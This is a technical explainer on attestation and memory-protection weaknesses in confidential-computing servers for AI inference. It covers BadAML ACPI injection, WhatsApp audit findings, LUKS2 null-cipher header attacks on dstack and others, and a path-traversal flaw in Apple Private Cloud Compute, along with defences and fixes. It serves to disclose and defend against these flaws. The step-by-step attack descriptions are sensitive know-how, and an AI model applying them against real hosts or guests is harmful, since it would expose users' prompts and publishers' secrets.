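Running the host's tables as code adds little risk in an ordinary virtual machine, because the hypervisor can already read and change the guest's memory. A confidential VM removes that access but still accepts the hypervisor's tables. The processor encrypts the guest's private memory pages and leaves other pages unencrypted so that the guest can share data with the host. This encryption keeps the host out of the private pages, but it doesn't protect them from AML, the bytecode in the tables, because the guest's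 kernel interprets it. When AML reads a private page, the processor decrypts the page as it would for any other kernel code.

### From the hypervisor to the kernel

QEMU writes the tables to match the guest's memory size, number of virtual CPUs and devices. It passes them through fw_cfg, the interface that also delivers the kernel in measured direct boot. The attack on an AMD guest works as follows.

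1. The attacker, who controls the host, adds a table with malicious AML to those that QEMU supplies.
2. The guest passes every check of measured direct boot, because the attacker has left the firmware, kernel, initrd and kernel command line alone.
3. OVMF also reads the ACPI tables and passes them to the kernel, but it has no expected hash for them.
4. The kernel starts, finds the device that the malicious table defines, and runs its initialisation routine.
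5. The routine rewrites part of the guest's memory, such as a script in the initrd that the kernel is about to run.
6. A client verifies the attestation report and sends its prompt.

OVMF checks the initrd, but the AML changes the copy in memory afterwards, and no later step hashes it again. The initrd normally sets up the remaining checks, including dm-verity, so the attacker can then disable them.

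### What the researchers tested

Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues presented the attack at the security conference Black Hat Europe in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024). Their academic paper, *BadAML* (2025), demonstrates working attacks on Linux and Windows guests. In the Linux attack, AML overwrites the initrd's start-up script, and the new script opens a command line with full control of the guest. The attacker uses it through the guest's serial console, a text connection to the host.

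Takekoshi and colleagues also built a defence and report testing it on 18 configurations of confidential VMs from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, covering both operating systems and both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX.

The researchers didn't control the cloud companies' hosts, so they could not send a table from the hypervisor. Meyer explains that they instead loaded it from inside the guest, using a Linux feature that replaces ACPI tables during boot. Their Linux demonstration therefore shows what hostile AML can do once the kernel has it, but not that a cloud host could deliver it. They also used an uncompressed initrd, which is easier to edit, and memory addresses they had looked up in advance.

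Meyer works at Edgeless Systems, whose product Contrast runs groups of containers in confidential VMs. The company controls its own test servers, so it could send the malicious table from QEMU through OVMF to the kernel. Finding something to overwrite was harder, because the initrd's address changed with the memory size and even with small edits to the malicious table. Searching for it byte by byte was too slow, because Linux stops AML loops after about 30 seconds.

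Edgeless solved this by planting a 16 MB file with a repeating pattern in the initrd. The AML checked memory every 8 MB, so it was certain to land inside the file, and then it changed the file's first four bytes. This proves that a host can write to a guest's private memory. A real attacker wouldn't have a planted file, so the search would be harder than in this test. But the Tokyo group had already shown how to turn a write to the right place into full control.

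Takekoshi and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the guest's operating system and the processor's architecture. Their evidence supports this claim for running the code, because both Linux and Windows interpret AML and neither AMD's nor Intel's encryption restricts it. But whether the attack stays hidden depends on the platform. On a TDX guest, OVMF hashes the ACPI tables into the run-time register RTMR0 before the kernel starts. Malicious AML can't undo that measurement, so a verifier that compares RTMR0 with a reference value will detect the extra table.

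The paper's claim that the attack leaves attestation unaffected is therefore too broad for TDX, though it holds if the verifier ignores RTMR0. For example, Tinfoil's combined reference-value format lists only RTMR1 and RTMR2, so comparing them would not reveal a changed table.

### A test write in WhatsApp's servers

Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp Private Processing two months after the Black Hat talk and found the same weakness there. In finding 17, Hess and colleagues describe a table they wrote for a fake device. The device's initialisation routine stored a recognisable four-byte value at an address they had chosen as safe to overwrite. They booted one of Meta's guests with the table, read that address from inside the guest and found the value.

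The test did no damage, but an attacker could use the same access to copy messages or encryption keys out of memory. The auditors rated the finding high in severity and medium in difficulty. They also warned that AML could reveal the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises at each boot to make other attacks harder.

Finding 22 concerns the fw_cfg device, which a guest operates through I/O ports, numbered channels for exchanging small amounts of data with hardware. In the audited guests, these ports stayed open after boot, along with those for a keyboard, a serial console and other devices. The auditors had QEMU offer an extra file through fw_cfg, and a program inside the guest then fetched it and copied it to a chosen memory address.

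That test is weaker evidence than the one in finding 17, because the auditors ran the copying program themselves with full control of the guest. It shows that fw_cfg can deliver any data the host chooses, but not that a host can place the data in private memory on its own. Hess and colleagues write that a real attacker would have to modify the hypervisor so that it interferes when the guest uses the ports. They rated the finding medium.

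They advised Meta to build the initrd and command line into the kernel file, so that one hash covers all three and fw_cfg no longer has to deliver them separately. They also recommended a list of permitted ports, which Meta added to the guest's kernel. The list blocks the serial port except in debug mode. The list can't fix finding 17 because the firmware fetches the ACPI tables before the kernel starts.

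### Three descriptions of Meta's fix

Meta fixed finding 17 by replacing OVMF with its modified version of Google's stage0 firmware. The published descriptions of the new check differ. Trail of Bits writes in its blog post that the boot loader verifies signatures on the ACPI tables. Meta refers in its October 2026 white paper to "checks against ACPI table corruption". Hess and colleagues write in their fix review that the launch digest covers the expected hash of the table, and that the boot loader checks the table from QEMU against that hash.

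These checks would give very different protection. ACPI tables normally carry a one-byte checksum to detect accidental corruption. If Meta's firmware verified only that checksum, an attacker could give a malicious table a valid checksum and the firmware would accept it.

A signature would stop an attacker without the signing key. But, as with secure boot, the host could still substitute any other table Meta had ever signed without changing the launch digest. A Meta employee who could get a malicious table signed would also succeed.

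A measured hash would protect the table the way measured direct boot protects the kernel. Tampering with the table changes the measurement only if the host also changes the expected hash, although the blog post says that any tampering does. If the host changes only the table, the launch digest stays correct and the boot loader has to halt.

The fix review is probably the most accurate of the three, because it is the most specific and is based on an examination of Meta's code changes. "Signatures" and "corruption" may be loose descriptions of the same comparison. The review mentions only the supplementary tables, or SSDTs. A complete check also has to cover the main table, the DSDT, because it contains AML too and an attacker could put malicious code there.

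Meta keeps a copy of the table and the QEMU command that generates it, and Hess and colleagues recommended publishing both. An outside researcher who has neither can confirm that the table hasn't changed but can't inspect its AML.

### The Contrast advisory

Edgeless Systems published a security advisory for Contrast on March 26, 2026, 15 months after the Black Hat talk and 10 months after Trail of Bits finished checking Meta's main fixes. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, lists a severity of 8.4 out of 10. The flaw affects Contrast versions before 1.18.0.

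Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* reproduces the advisory, which lists both of Contrast's AMD platforms as vulnerable, including the one for servers with GPUs. On such an inference server, malicious AML could read prompts in the guest's memory even if the GPU passed its own checks. Contrast's TDX platform was not vulnerable, because its attestation covers the tables through RTMR0. The advisory also warns that the problem applies generally to confidential computing systems that use ACPI.

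### What the defences cost

| Defence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off ACPI | The guest may not recognise extra cores, PCI devices or interrupt controllers | Nothing in this attack |
| Build fixed tables into the firmware | The guest can't use hardware that the host adds later | Someone has to review the tables |
| Put the expected hash in measured memory, as Meta does | Any change to the tables changes the launch digest | Someone has to review the tables |
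| Measure the tables into a TDX register | The verifier needs a reference value for every permitted set of tables | Malicious AML still runs, and a careless verifier may miss it |
| Measure them into a virtual TPM on AMD | The guest needs an extra layer of software | Same as for a TDX register |
| Block AML from private memory | Someone has to maintain a kernel change | Bugs in the AML interpreter itself |

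Turning off ACPI is unattractive for an inference server because its GPUs are PCI devices. Fixed tables are more practical if every server has the same number of processors and GPUs, since the publisher then needs only one firmware build, which the launch digest covers. Meyer rejected fixed tables because Contrast depends on devices that the host adds as needed.

Measuring the tables preserves this flexibility but makes verification harder. Suppose a publisher offers eight memory sizes, six CPU counts and four GPU counts. If each combination produces different tables, the verifier needs 192 reference values, and an auditor has to check that none of those table sets contains harmful AML. Meyer also considered sending the full tables to the verifier for analysis. That would be easier to audit, but Edgeless would have to write and maintain a program that can tell safe AML from dangerous. Takekoshi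 and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask who would audit tables from an untrusted cloud.

An AMD guest has no run-time registers, so it needs a virtual TPM to record the tables. When Trail of Bits reported its finding 17 to AMD, the company recommended a virtual TPM such as the one in the open-source project COCONUT-SVSM. Because this virtual TPM has more privilege than the kernel, malicious AML that takes over the kernel can't erase the record of the tables. Meyer wrote in July 2026 that COCONUT-SVSM was not ready for production and that cloud companies generally didn't offer it. Contrast therefore could not rely on it.

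Edgeless also tried inspecting the tables in OVMF. Its prototype allowed AML to use only a few known memory regions and stopped tables from loading further tables. The company abandoned this approach because the rules grew complicated and QEMU's instructions for assembling the tables could change them after inspection.

### Blocking AML from private memory

Edgeless chose the defence that Takekoshi and colleagues had proposed, a sandbox around the AML interpreter. Each time AML tries to read or write memory, the kernel checks whether the page is private. If it is, a read returns zero and a write has no effect. AML can still use shared pages, but the host can read and change those anyway. When Edgeless repeated its attack with the sandbox on, the planted file kept its original contents.

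Legitimate AML mostly works under this rule because it controls devices, and the guest communicates with devices through unencrypted memory. Takekoshi and colleagues report that normal AML used only unencrypted regions in all 18 cloud configurations. But Meyer notes that their version contains an exception that lets AML read certain firmware regions on Microsoft Azure. Edgeless removed the exception because Contrast doesn't run on Azure, but a general-purpose kernel might need it.

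The Linux version of the original sandbox took 396 lines of code. The sandbox slowed each AML memory access by 14.7% on Linux and 75.8% on Windows. These delays hardly matter to an inference server because AML accesses memory only a few times, mostly during boot.

With the sandbox, a verifier also needs no reference values for the tables, because the sandbox is part of the kernel, which the launch digest already covers under measured direct boot. The Contrast advisory says that the sandbox "mitigates the attack completely". That is fair for the published attack, which depends on AML writing to private memory. But the kernel still interprets code from a hostile host, so a bug in the interpreter could allow another attack.

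Other projects would benefit if standard Linux included this protection. In April 2026, Foing submitted a patch (*ACPI*) to the kernel's developers that would add it for AMD and Intel guests. The patch, which adds 134 lines, blocks access to private pages and reports an error. It also blocks access if the kernel can't determine whether a page is private.

The patch doesn't appear to have been merged into Linux. Two months after Foing submitted it, the patch-tracking site Patchew showed no replies or revised version. In late July, Meyer still described Contrast's sandbox as a separate change that Edgeless applies to its own kernel. A publisher that builds an AMD inference server with an ordinary Linux kernel therefore has to add such a patch itself or protect the tables another way.

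## Encrypted disks: releasing keys after attestation, and headers the host can rewrite

The attacks so far mainly threatened users' prompts. A measured boot chain can also protect a model publisher's secrets, such as weights running on somebody else's hardware. For example, a bank might want to run a commercial model in its own data centre so that customer records never leave the building, while the publisher wants to stop the bank from copying the weights. Because the bank owns the disks, the publisher has to encrypt the weights as well as hash them.

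The guest then needs the decryption key. A key service outside the guest holds the key and sends it only after somebody has checked the guest's attestation report. The publisher can't put the key in the initrd or on the kernel command line, because the host can read both.

### Releasing a key to a measured guest

NVIDIA publishes a reference design for this arrangement, which it last updated in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives these steps:

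1. The publisher builds and signs the guest image and encrypts the weights. It gives the key service the keys and a release policy, which says what evidence a guest must present.
2. The operator configures the firmware and the GPUs' confidential mode, then launches the publisher's image.
3. The verifier sends the guest a fresh random number.
4. A program in the guest collects the processor's report, the GPUs' evidence and the guest's measurements, all bound to that number.
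5. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, revoked certificates, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state.
6. The key service confirms the guest's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key over an encrypted channel.
7. The guest decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the inference server starts to accept requests.

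With Tinfoil, the user's software compares the measurements and refuses to connect if they are wrong. Here the verifier applies the publisher's policy, and a guest that fails the check can't decrypt the weights. A mistake is also harder to repair. A user's client can refuse the next connection, but if the key ever reaches a guest that leaks it, the host can decrypt its copy of the weights and keep them.

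After any update to the guest, NVIDIA has the publisher record and approve the new measurements before the guest can get production keys.

The publisher's check does little to protect the people who send prompts. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats the design doesn't cover, including a malicious guest image from the publisher, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs prompts, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, side channels and physical attacks. The operator can still switch the machine off. In the bank's case, the publisher's image could copy customer records and still pass every check, because the publisher also chose the reference values. The bank can limit the damage by controlling the guest's network connections, and NVIDIA suggests source review or reproducible builds where the stakes are high.

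NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a build that the company validated on AMD servers with eight GPUs each, using attestation and key services from the security company Fortanix. The sample QEMU command for AMD falls short of the design because it passes no kernel to the firmware and doesn't turn on the table of kernel hashes. The guest therefore starts whatever kernel is on its disk, and the launch digest covers only the firmware. The command also attaches a store for saved firmware settings, which QEMU's own documentation advises against. A key service that relied on this digest alone could release the key to the weights to a kernel the host chose. The validated build includes a unified kernel image, so its launch script may do more than the sample.

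### Where the publisher keeps the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (an AI security company) and Anthropic, sets out the publisher's requirements. Only the inference program that the publisher approved may read the model's weights and architecture. The publisher must be able to confirm which program is requesting them and audit where they go inside it. The paper assumes that the publisher, the user and the operator all distrust one another, so it calls for all three to be able to inspect the program's source code and check that the binary matches it.

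In the paper's design, the guest creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. The key service uses that public key to encrypt the key for the model weights, so a host that intercepts the reply can't decrypt it. The paper compares three places to run the key service.

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's account with the cloud company that runs the guest | The cloud may have built-in support for checking reports | Anyone who takes over the account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights, and so can the cloud company |
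| A machine that the publisher controls | The cloud company can't edit the policy | The publisher has to store keys safely and check reports correctly |
| Inside the confidential environment | The key never leaves protected memory | The service may have no safe place to keep the key when it restarts |

For models whose theft would be most dangerous, the paper follows a RAND report on securing weights, which requires keys to stay inside the confidential environment.

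In NVIDIA's steps, the publisher loads its keys into an "on-prem" key service. If that means the bank's premises, the bank would run the machine that holds the key to weights it isn't supposed to read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a software policy can't protect the key from whoever controls that machine.

The release policy can also be wrong. If it accepts a guest in debug mode, the host can read the key from the guest's memory. If it still accepts an old version of the guest with a known flaw, the host can boot that version and exploit the flaw once the key arrives. The paper calls this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Publishing a fixed guest doesn't prevent it unless the publisher also removes the old measurements from the policy. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a guest needs to load the weights.

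### How dstack uses Intel's registers

dstack is an open-source system for running Docker containers in confidential VMs on Intel TDX. Its key service also runs in a confidential VM, so a verifier can check that service's report too. Phala, the company behind dstack, documents what each register covers.

| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The guest's initial memory, which holds the boot firmware |
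| RTMR0 | The virtual hardware |
| RTMR1 | The kernel |
| RTMR2 | The kernel command line and initrd |
| RTMR3 | The application's ID and configuration, the guest's instance ID and the identity of the key service |

The command line contains the root file system's dm-verity hash, so RTMR2 also commits to the operating system. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) assigns the registers slightly differently, with the firmware in RTMR0 and the initrd in RTMR1. Phala's version is more likely to be right, because it matches COCOON's registers and because the audit elsewhere places the firmware's hash in MRTD.

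The application's configuration file, `app-compose.json`, lists the containers, the environment variables that the operator may set, and an optional script to run first. Before the guest requests any keys, its setup program hashes this file and extends RTMR3 with the hash as an event called `compose-hash`. It also extends the register with events for the application's ID and the instance ID, and then with an event that marks the end of the boot measurements.

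A verifier receives the signed report and the event log, and checks them as follows:

1. It verifies the signature with Intel's certificates, and confirms that the report contains its own random number or the public key it expects.
2. It computes MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 from the published system image and the guest's hardware settings, and compares them with the report. A dstack tool can do the computation on a machine without TDX.
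3. It replays the log's RTMR3 events, starting from zero, and compares the result with RTMR3 in the report.
4. It compares the log's `compose-hash` with the hash of the configuration file it approved, and checks that it trusts the key service named in the log.

Suppose the host starts the guest with an altered configuration file. If the host sends the true log, step 4 exposes the wrong `compose-hash`. If it writes the approved hash into the log instead, the result of the replay in step 3 won't match the signed value of RTMR3.

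Step 2 matters for the application too, because an altered operating system could record the approved hash in RTMR3 and start a different application. Phala also offers a shorter check, in which the user examines RTMR3 and relies on Phala's online service to verify the hardware and operating system. The user then has to trust Phala's result, because RTMR3 is only meaningful if the hardware and operating system are sound.

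### The 2025 audit and its follow-up

Two consultants from zkSecurity reviewed dstack between May 26 and June 13, 2025. They examined the code for attested connections, the guest's agent and setup program, and the recipes for the guest image. The key service and `dcap-qvl`, the library that verifies Intel's reports, were out of scope, though some findings concern them. The audit lists 14 findings: one high severity, seven medium, four low and two informational.

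The high-severity finding is that dstack built OVMF in a configuration whose documentation treats the host as trusted. Phala switched to the configuration meant for a hostile host. The table lists other findings that affect what a report or measurement proves.

| Finding | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The library checked only one of eight debug flags | Medium | It now requires all eight to be zero |
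| The configuration could name a container by a changeable tag | Medium | Phala agreed to require image digests in production |
| The image included an agent that could run commands for the host | Medium | Phala removed it |
| The library didn't check for revoked certificates | Low | Phala added the check |
| Copied Intel code and a built-in root certificate had no stated origin | Low | Phala documented both |
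| RTMR3 left out two settings files from the host | Low | Phala explained why it considers this safe |

The debug gap was not exploitable at the time because Intel had reserved the other seven flags for future use. If Intel had later assigned one of them, an old verifier could have accepted a guest that the host could inspect.

The missing revocation check was more pressing because Intel's list of June 12, 2025 already included certificates revoked because their keys had been compromised. A key service that used `dcap-qvl` would have accepted a report forged with such a key.

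An auditor could not easily tell whether the copied code was genuine. Every report check depends on Intel's root certificate, and the source contained parts of that certificate as a bare list of numbers.

zkSecurity recommended a separate audit of `dcap-qvl`. In January 2026, a researcher reported further problems to Phala, which fixed them and told operators to upgrade to dstack 0.5.6. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Dcap-Qvl package* (2026) describes one in that library. It downloaded Intel's description of the genuine Quoting Enclave, the program that signs TDX reports, but didn't verify the signature on the description. Without that check, a verifier can't be sure that Intel's program signed the report and not an impostor.

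Another finding, rated medium, was that the key service in the test setup from dstack's instructions had no policy on which configurations could receive an application's keys. It needs one because dstack ties the keys to the application's ID, which stays the same when the configuration changes so that an updated application can still read its data. A host could add a script to `app-compose.json`, and the service would release the same keys even though RTMR3 would record the change. The script would run with full control of the guest and could leak the keys. Phala expanded its documentation in response. Operators can list approved configurations in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain, which the key service checks.

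zkSecurity also found that the host could replace an application's encrypted environment variables. A customer encrypts these with the application's public key so that the host can't read them. But the host can get the same public key and encrypt values of its own. If the configuration allows a variable named `API_KEY`, the host could substitute a key for its own account at some outside service, and the application might send data there. The customer's original value stays secret throughout.

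### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Encryption kept that value secret but didn't show who had written its replacement. Disks raise the same issue. Secrecy means the host can't read the data, integrity means it can't change the data unnoticed, and freshness means it can't restore an older version.

| Protection | Secrecy | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux's default disk encryption | Yes | No | No |
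| Authenticated disk encryption | Yes | Yes | No |
| dm-verity with a measured root hash | No | Yes | Yes, for data that never changes |

With default encryption, the host can damage a block but can't choose what the guest will then read from it. The encryption also leaks some information. Red Hat notes that writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes, so a host that watches the disk can tell when a block returns to an earlier value. The host can also guess where important files are if it has a similar guest to compare with this one.

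A publisher can give secret weights all three properties by encrypting the volume and protecting it with dm-verity. The root hash then rules out every other version of the volume, though the volume is only as recent as the release that the verifier accepts. A disk that the guest writes to can't use dm-verity, so it still lacks freshness.

### An encrypted disk on the host's terms

Encryption keeps the guest's data secret from the host only if the host didn't choose the cipher or the key. In LUKS2, the standard Linux format for encrypted disks, both depend on a header at the start of the disk. The header contains one or more keyslots, each holding a passphrase-encrypted copy of the volume key, which encrypts the data. Its settings specify the cipher for each keyslot and for the data.

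In dstack, the released key is the passphrase for the LUKS2 disk. The host supplies the disk, including its header, and LUKS2 doesn't authenticate the header's settings, including the choice of cipher. It permits `cipher_null-ecb`, a cipher that returns its input unchanged. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes two ways to exploit this.

In one attack, the host doesn't need to know anything about the guest's keys. It prepares a disk whose keyslot uses the null cipher and contains a volume key of the host's choice. The guest boots, passes attestation and receives its genuine disk key. This key opens the disk because a null keyslot accepts any passphrase. The guest then encrypts its secrets with a volume key that the host knows. If the header also specifies the null cipher for the data, the guest writes its secrets unencrypted.

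In the other attack, the host copies a header that the guest created earlier and changes only the data cipher, setting it to the null cipher. The keyslot is unchanged, so the guest's passphrase still unlocks it, and the guest then writes plaintext to the disk.

The null cipher exposes only what the guest writes after the host has changed the header. Data that the guest encrypted earlier stays encrypted under the old volume key. Trail of Bits writes that an attacker can extract all the confidential data on the disk, which is too broad for the null cipher alone. But Trail of Bits also points to a 2021 flaw in which an altered header made the automatic recovery process decrypt an entire disk.

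The host can also put files on the disk for the guest to read. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59054 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw in dstack exposed the keys for the guest's private network connection, and planted data could have compromised the running guest. Secret weights would be at risk if the guest saved a decrypted copy to such a disk. NVIDIA's design lets a guest write weights to encrypted storage when the policy allows it, so the publisher needs to know how the guest opens that storage.

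The attestation report stays correct during the attack, because no register covers the header. The attack contradicts Phala's verification guide, which offers a proof that "no compromise is possible" if every check on its list passes. The proof assumes that an attacker has to alter something the checks cover. A guest running dstack before version 0.5.4 could pass every check and then write its secrets to a disk that the host could read. zkSecurity's audit a few months earlier covered the disk setup program but did not report the problem.

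### Which systems had the flaw and how they fixed it

Trail of Bits counts eight affected systems and knows of no attacks that used the flaw. The table combines Trail of Bits' list of patches with Edgeless's advisory for Contrast. Corgea's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* reproduces that advisory.

| Systems | Response |
|---|---|
| Flashbots tdx-init, Fortanix Salmiac | The guest verifies a keyed checksum of the header |
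| dstack, Edgeless Constellation, Oasis ROFL, Cosmian VM, Secret Network | The guest checks the header's settings |
| Edgeless Contrast | Version 1.12.1 includes a newer cryptsetup |
| Confidential Containers | The developers said the affected code was not in production and planned to address the problem as they finished it |

Some systems mistakenly assumed that a volume was encrypted if it opened successfully. Constellation, for example, treated a volume as confidential if its disk key opened it, according to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

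The disclosure dates conflict. Trail of Bits says it found the problem on October 8, 2025 and told dstack's developers on October 18. The US database had already published the dstack flaw on September 12, so the October timeline is probably wrong.

The maintainers of cryptsetup, the Linux tool that opens these disks, replied that LUKS was never meant to provide integrity in this setting. They added that older disks need the null cipher. Version 2.8.1 refuses a null keyslot when the passphrase isn't empty, which blocks the attack that needs no knowledge of the guest's keys. It still accepts the null cipher for the data, so the attack with a copied header works unless the guest makes a further check. Edgeless acknowledges in its advisory that reading LUKS headers "remains a large attack surface".

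A guest should first copy the header into its own memory and then use only that copy, as Meta's package loader does with containers. Trail of Bits suggests three ways to check the copy:

- The guest can compute a keyed checksum, called a MAC, when it creates the disk and verify it at each boot. The host can't produce a valid MAC for an altered header without the key.
- It can compare the settings with a short list of permitted values. This works with existing disks, but each project needs its own list. Trail of Bits' sample script would reject dstack's disks, for example, because dstack derives keys from passphrases with a different function.
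- It can add the header's settings to the attestation measurements and let the key service decide whether to accept them.

Trail of Bits prefers the MAC because it covers the entire header. The MAC doesn't prove that the header is current, since the host can restore an older header together with its valid MAC.

A host can also write a header that uses strong ciphers. Red Hat describes a guest whose disk key is sealed to a virtual TPM, meaning it is encrypted so that only that TPM can recover it. Anyone can seal a key this way, because the TPM's public key isn't secret. An attacker can therefore encrypt a public guest image, seal the disk key to the TPM and keep a copy of the key. The guest opens the disk normally and the ciphers pass inspection, but the attacker can decrypt everything on the disk. As a defence, Red Hat proposes signed evidence that a trusted environment created the key. dstack's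 disk key is secret, so a host can't build a working keyslot for it once the guest refuses null ciphers.

Patching the guest isn't enough, because the host chooses which version to boot. Trail of Bits advises verifiers to reject reports from versions older than the fix. If a key service still approves dstack 0.5.3, the host can start that version, let it collect the genuine disk key and give it a disk with a null keyslot.

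## Apple Private Cloud Compute: one company signs the software and makes the chip

The confidential VMs described so far all accept something from a host they can't trust, such as a settings disk, a hardware table or a disk header. Apple's own AI servers have no separate host and guest. They run Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designs the chip in these servers, writes and signs the operating system, and runs the inference software directly on it. Users of these servers don't depend on AMD, Intel or NVIDIA, but all the evidence about Apple's software comes from an Apple chip. Since June 2026, Apple has also run part of PCC on Google Cloud, with Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

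### From the Boot ROM to a closed list of programs

PCC's operating system is a reduced and hardened version of iOS, and its servers start much as an iPhone does. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an account of a flaw in PCC by the security company Sentry, describes the last two steps below.

1. The main processor runs the Boot ROM, unchangeable code that Apple builds into the chip during manufacture.
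2. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor on the same chip, starts from its own Boot ROM. It checks the hash and signature of its operating system, sepOS. If the signature is invalid, Apple designed the Secure Enclave to stay unusable until the chip resets.
3. Apple's boot loader, iBoot, checks and starts the kernel.
4. A program named `darwin-init` reads the server's configuration, then downloads and installs cryptexes. These are signed packages of code and data that contain PCC's services.
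5. `darwin-init` restarts every program outside the kernel, and the server can then accept requests. If any cryptex fails to install, this restart doesn't happen and no services run.

Signature checks don't show a user which release is running, so the Secure Enclave also produces an attestation report. On Apple devices in general, these reports include a hash of sepOS and a hash of the boot manifest, a signed file that contains measurements of the other firmware. The chip saves these hashes in hardware registers during boot.

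*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of the design, explains what prevents new code from loading later. The server runs only programs whose hashes appear in a list called a trust cache. Apple signs the list for one particular server, and nobody can add to it after the Secure Enclave loads it. The server also blocks code that a program generates while running. These restrictions let a user rely on the list for as long as the server stays up, whereas an AMD launch digest describes only the moment of launch.

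The lock doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in a permitted program. Apple tries to reduce that risk by isolating programs from one another and writing the parts that control inference in Swift, which prevents many memory errors. It also left out remote shells and debugging tools, which administrators normally use to inspect a server.

### What an iPhone checks before it sends a prompt

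The user's device chooses which servers can read a request:

1. It asks for servers through a relay that another company operates, so Apple doesn't see its internet address. Apple's load balancer returns a small set of servers.
2. It checks that each server has a certificate from Apple for keys rooted in that server's Secure Enclave.
3. It compares each server's measurements with the releases in Apple's transparency log.
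4. It encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key to the public keys of the servers that passed. The load balancer and the relay can't decrypt it.

A PCC server may pass work to others. According to the contents list of Apple's security guide, as captured by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, the first server then validates the others' attestations on the user's behalf, as Tinfoil's router does.

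As with Meta's log, an entry doesn't mean that anyone has examined the release. Apple promises to publish the binaries within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant software update is available, whichever is sooner. A release could therefore process prompts for weeks before an outsider can inspect it. Apple also publishes the log itself, whereas Meta relies on Cloudflare to keep its log.

### Model files and settings

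Apple protects model files with the same mechanism it uses for macOS's Signed System Volume. Like dm-verity, this mechanism checks data against a tree of hashes as the system reads it.

This protects the model that Apple chose, but doesn't let outsiders identify it. Apple promises to log the measurements of all code and to publish "all relevant executables", but model weights are neither code nor executables. Its research tools run demonstration models. PCC users have no copy of the weights, so they can't rebuild a root hash as Tinfoil users can for a public model.

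Settings are harder to fix in advance because Apple can change some of them without rebooting the server. The guide has a chapter on the "runtime-configurable properties" and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a running server's behaviour. Its appendices describe each server's system configuration and list the programs that read run-time settings.

Apple limits these changes mainly through the closed trust cache, which prevents a new setting or asset from bringing in a new program. Apple's requirements for PCC also rule out any mechanism that gives staff more privileged access at run time. Log entries and metrics may leave the server only if Apple has specified and audited them in advance. But a trust cache doesn't control the values that a permitted program receives. As with WhatsApp's filtered settings, someone has to confirm that each program handles every permitted value safely.

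### A log setting planted during boot

Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of Sentry (Belfiore, 2026, *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*), found a way to plant a setting before the services started. The flaw was in how `darwin-init` unpacked a downloaded cryptex. `darwin-init` identified the archive type from the first four bytes and used a general-purpose function for any type it didn't recognise. That function added each file name in the archive to the destination folder's name without checking the file name.

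The destination was `/var/tmp/darwin-init/cryptex/<UUID>/`, where `<UUID>` stands for a unique identifier. In a file path, `..` means the folder above. Four of them lead up to `/var`, so a file named `../../../../db/example` would end up in `/var/db/`, outside the folder meant for the package.

Two checks could have stopped this. One was a function for validating the cryptex configuration, but in Apple's published source code the function was empty. The other was an optional SHA-256 digest for each package, which an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave out.

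Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes the rest of the attack. Selmanaj put a valid cryptex in the archive, because a failed installation would have stopped the boot. He also added a settings file for PCC's logging service, which starts if it finds this file. The file set his server as the destination for the service's logs. The logs contained request identifiers, the names of the apps that made requests, token counts and response times. The list of leaked values doesn't include prompt text, though the token counts revealed the length of the prompts.

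The attestation report did not change, because it covered the approved software and cryptexes but not files on the writable data volume that could alter what the software did. WhatsApp's settings disk had the same weakness, although PCC has no hostile hypervisor that could supply such a disk. Apple erases the data volume by changing its encryption key whenever the Secure Enclave restarts, but the planted file survived because the final step of the boot restarts only the programs outside the kernel. An attacker would have had to plant the file again after each full restart.

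Selmanaj tested the attack only in Apple's research environment. To use it on a real server, an attacker would need to control the configuration the server receives. Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public list of software flaws, refers to "an attacker in a privileged network position". The flaw is still serious, because PCC is supposed to protect users from Apple's own staff.

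Apple paid him $150,000 and fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 by improving how `darwin-init` validates paths. The fix prevents the published attack, but if the data volume remains unmeasured, another bug that lets someone write to it could also be missing from the report.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, announced the environment that Selmanaj used. The environment runs PCC's software in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can download each release's binaries, check the log's consistency, boot a release, and modify or debug it. Apple also includes unencrypted versions of sepOS and iBoot.

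Programs outside the kernel run exactly as they do on a real server, so Selmanaj's result is good evidence about production software. But Apple had to adapt the kernel and the boot process, and the environment uses a virtual Secure Enclave. Tests there can't reveal a flaw in the physical chip or its Boot ROM, which the rest of the chain depends on.

Apple publishes source code for some important components, under a licence that limits its use. They include the code that builds and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log check, and the logging service's filter. It also pays for reports of flaws:

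| Demonstrated attack | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Remotely running any code with any privileges | $1,000,000 |
| Remotely obtaining request data outside PCC's protected servers | $250,000 |
| Obtaining such data from a privileged network position | $150,000 |
| Running unattested code | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration error | $50,000 |

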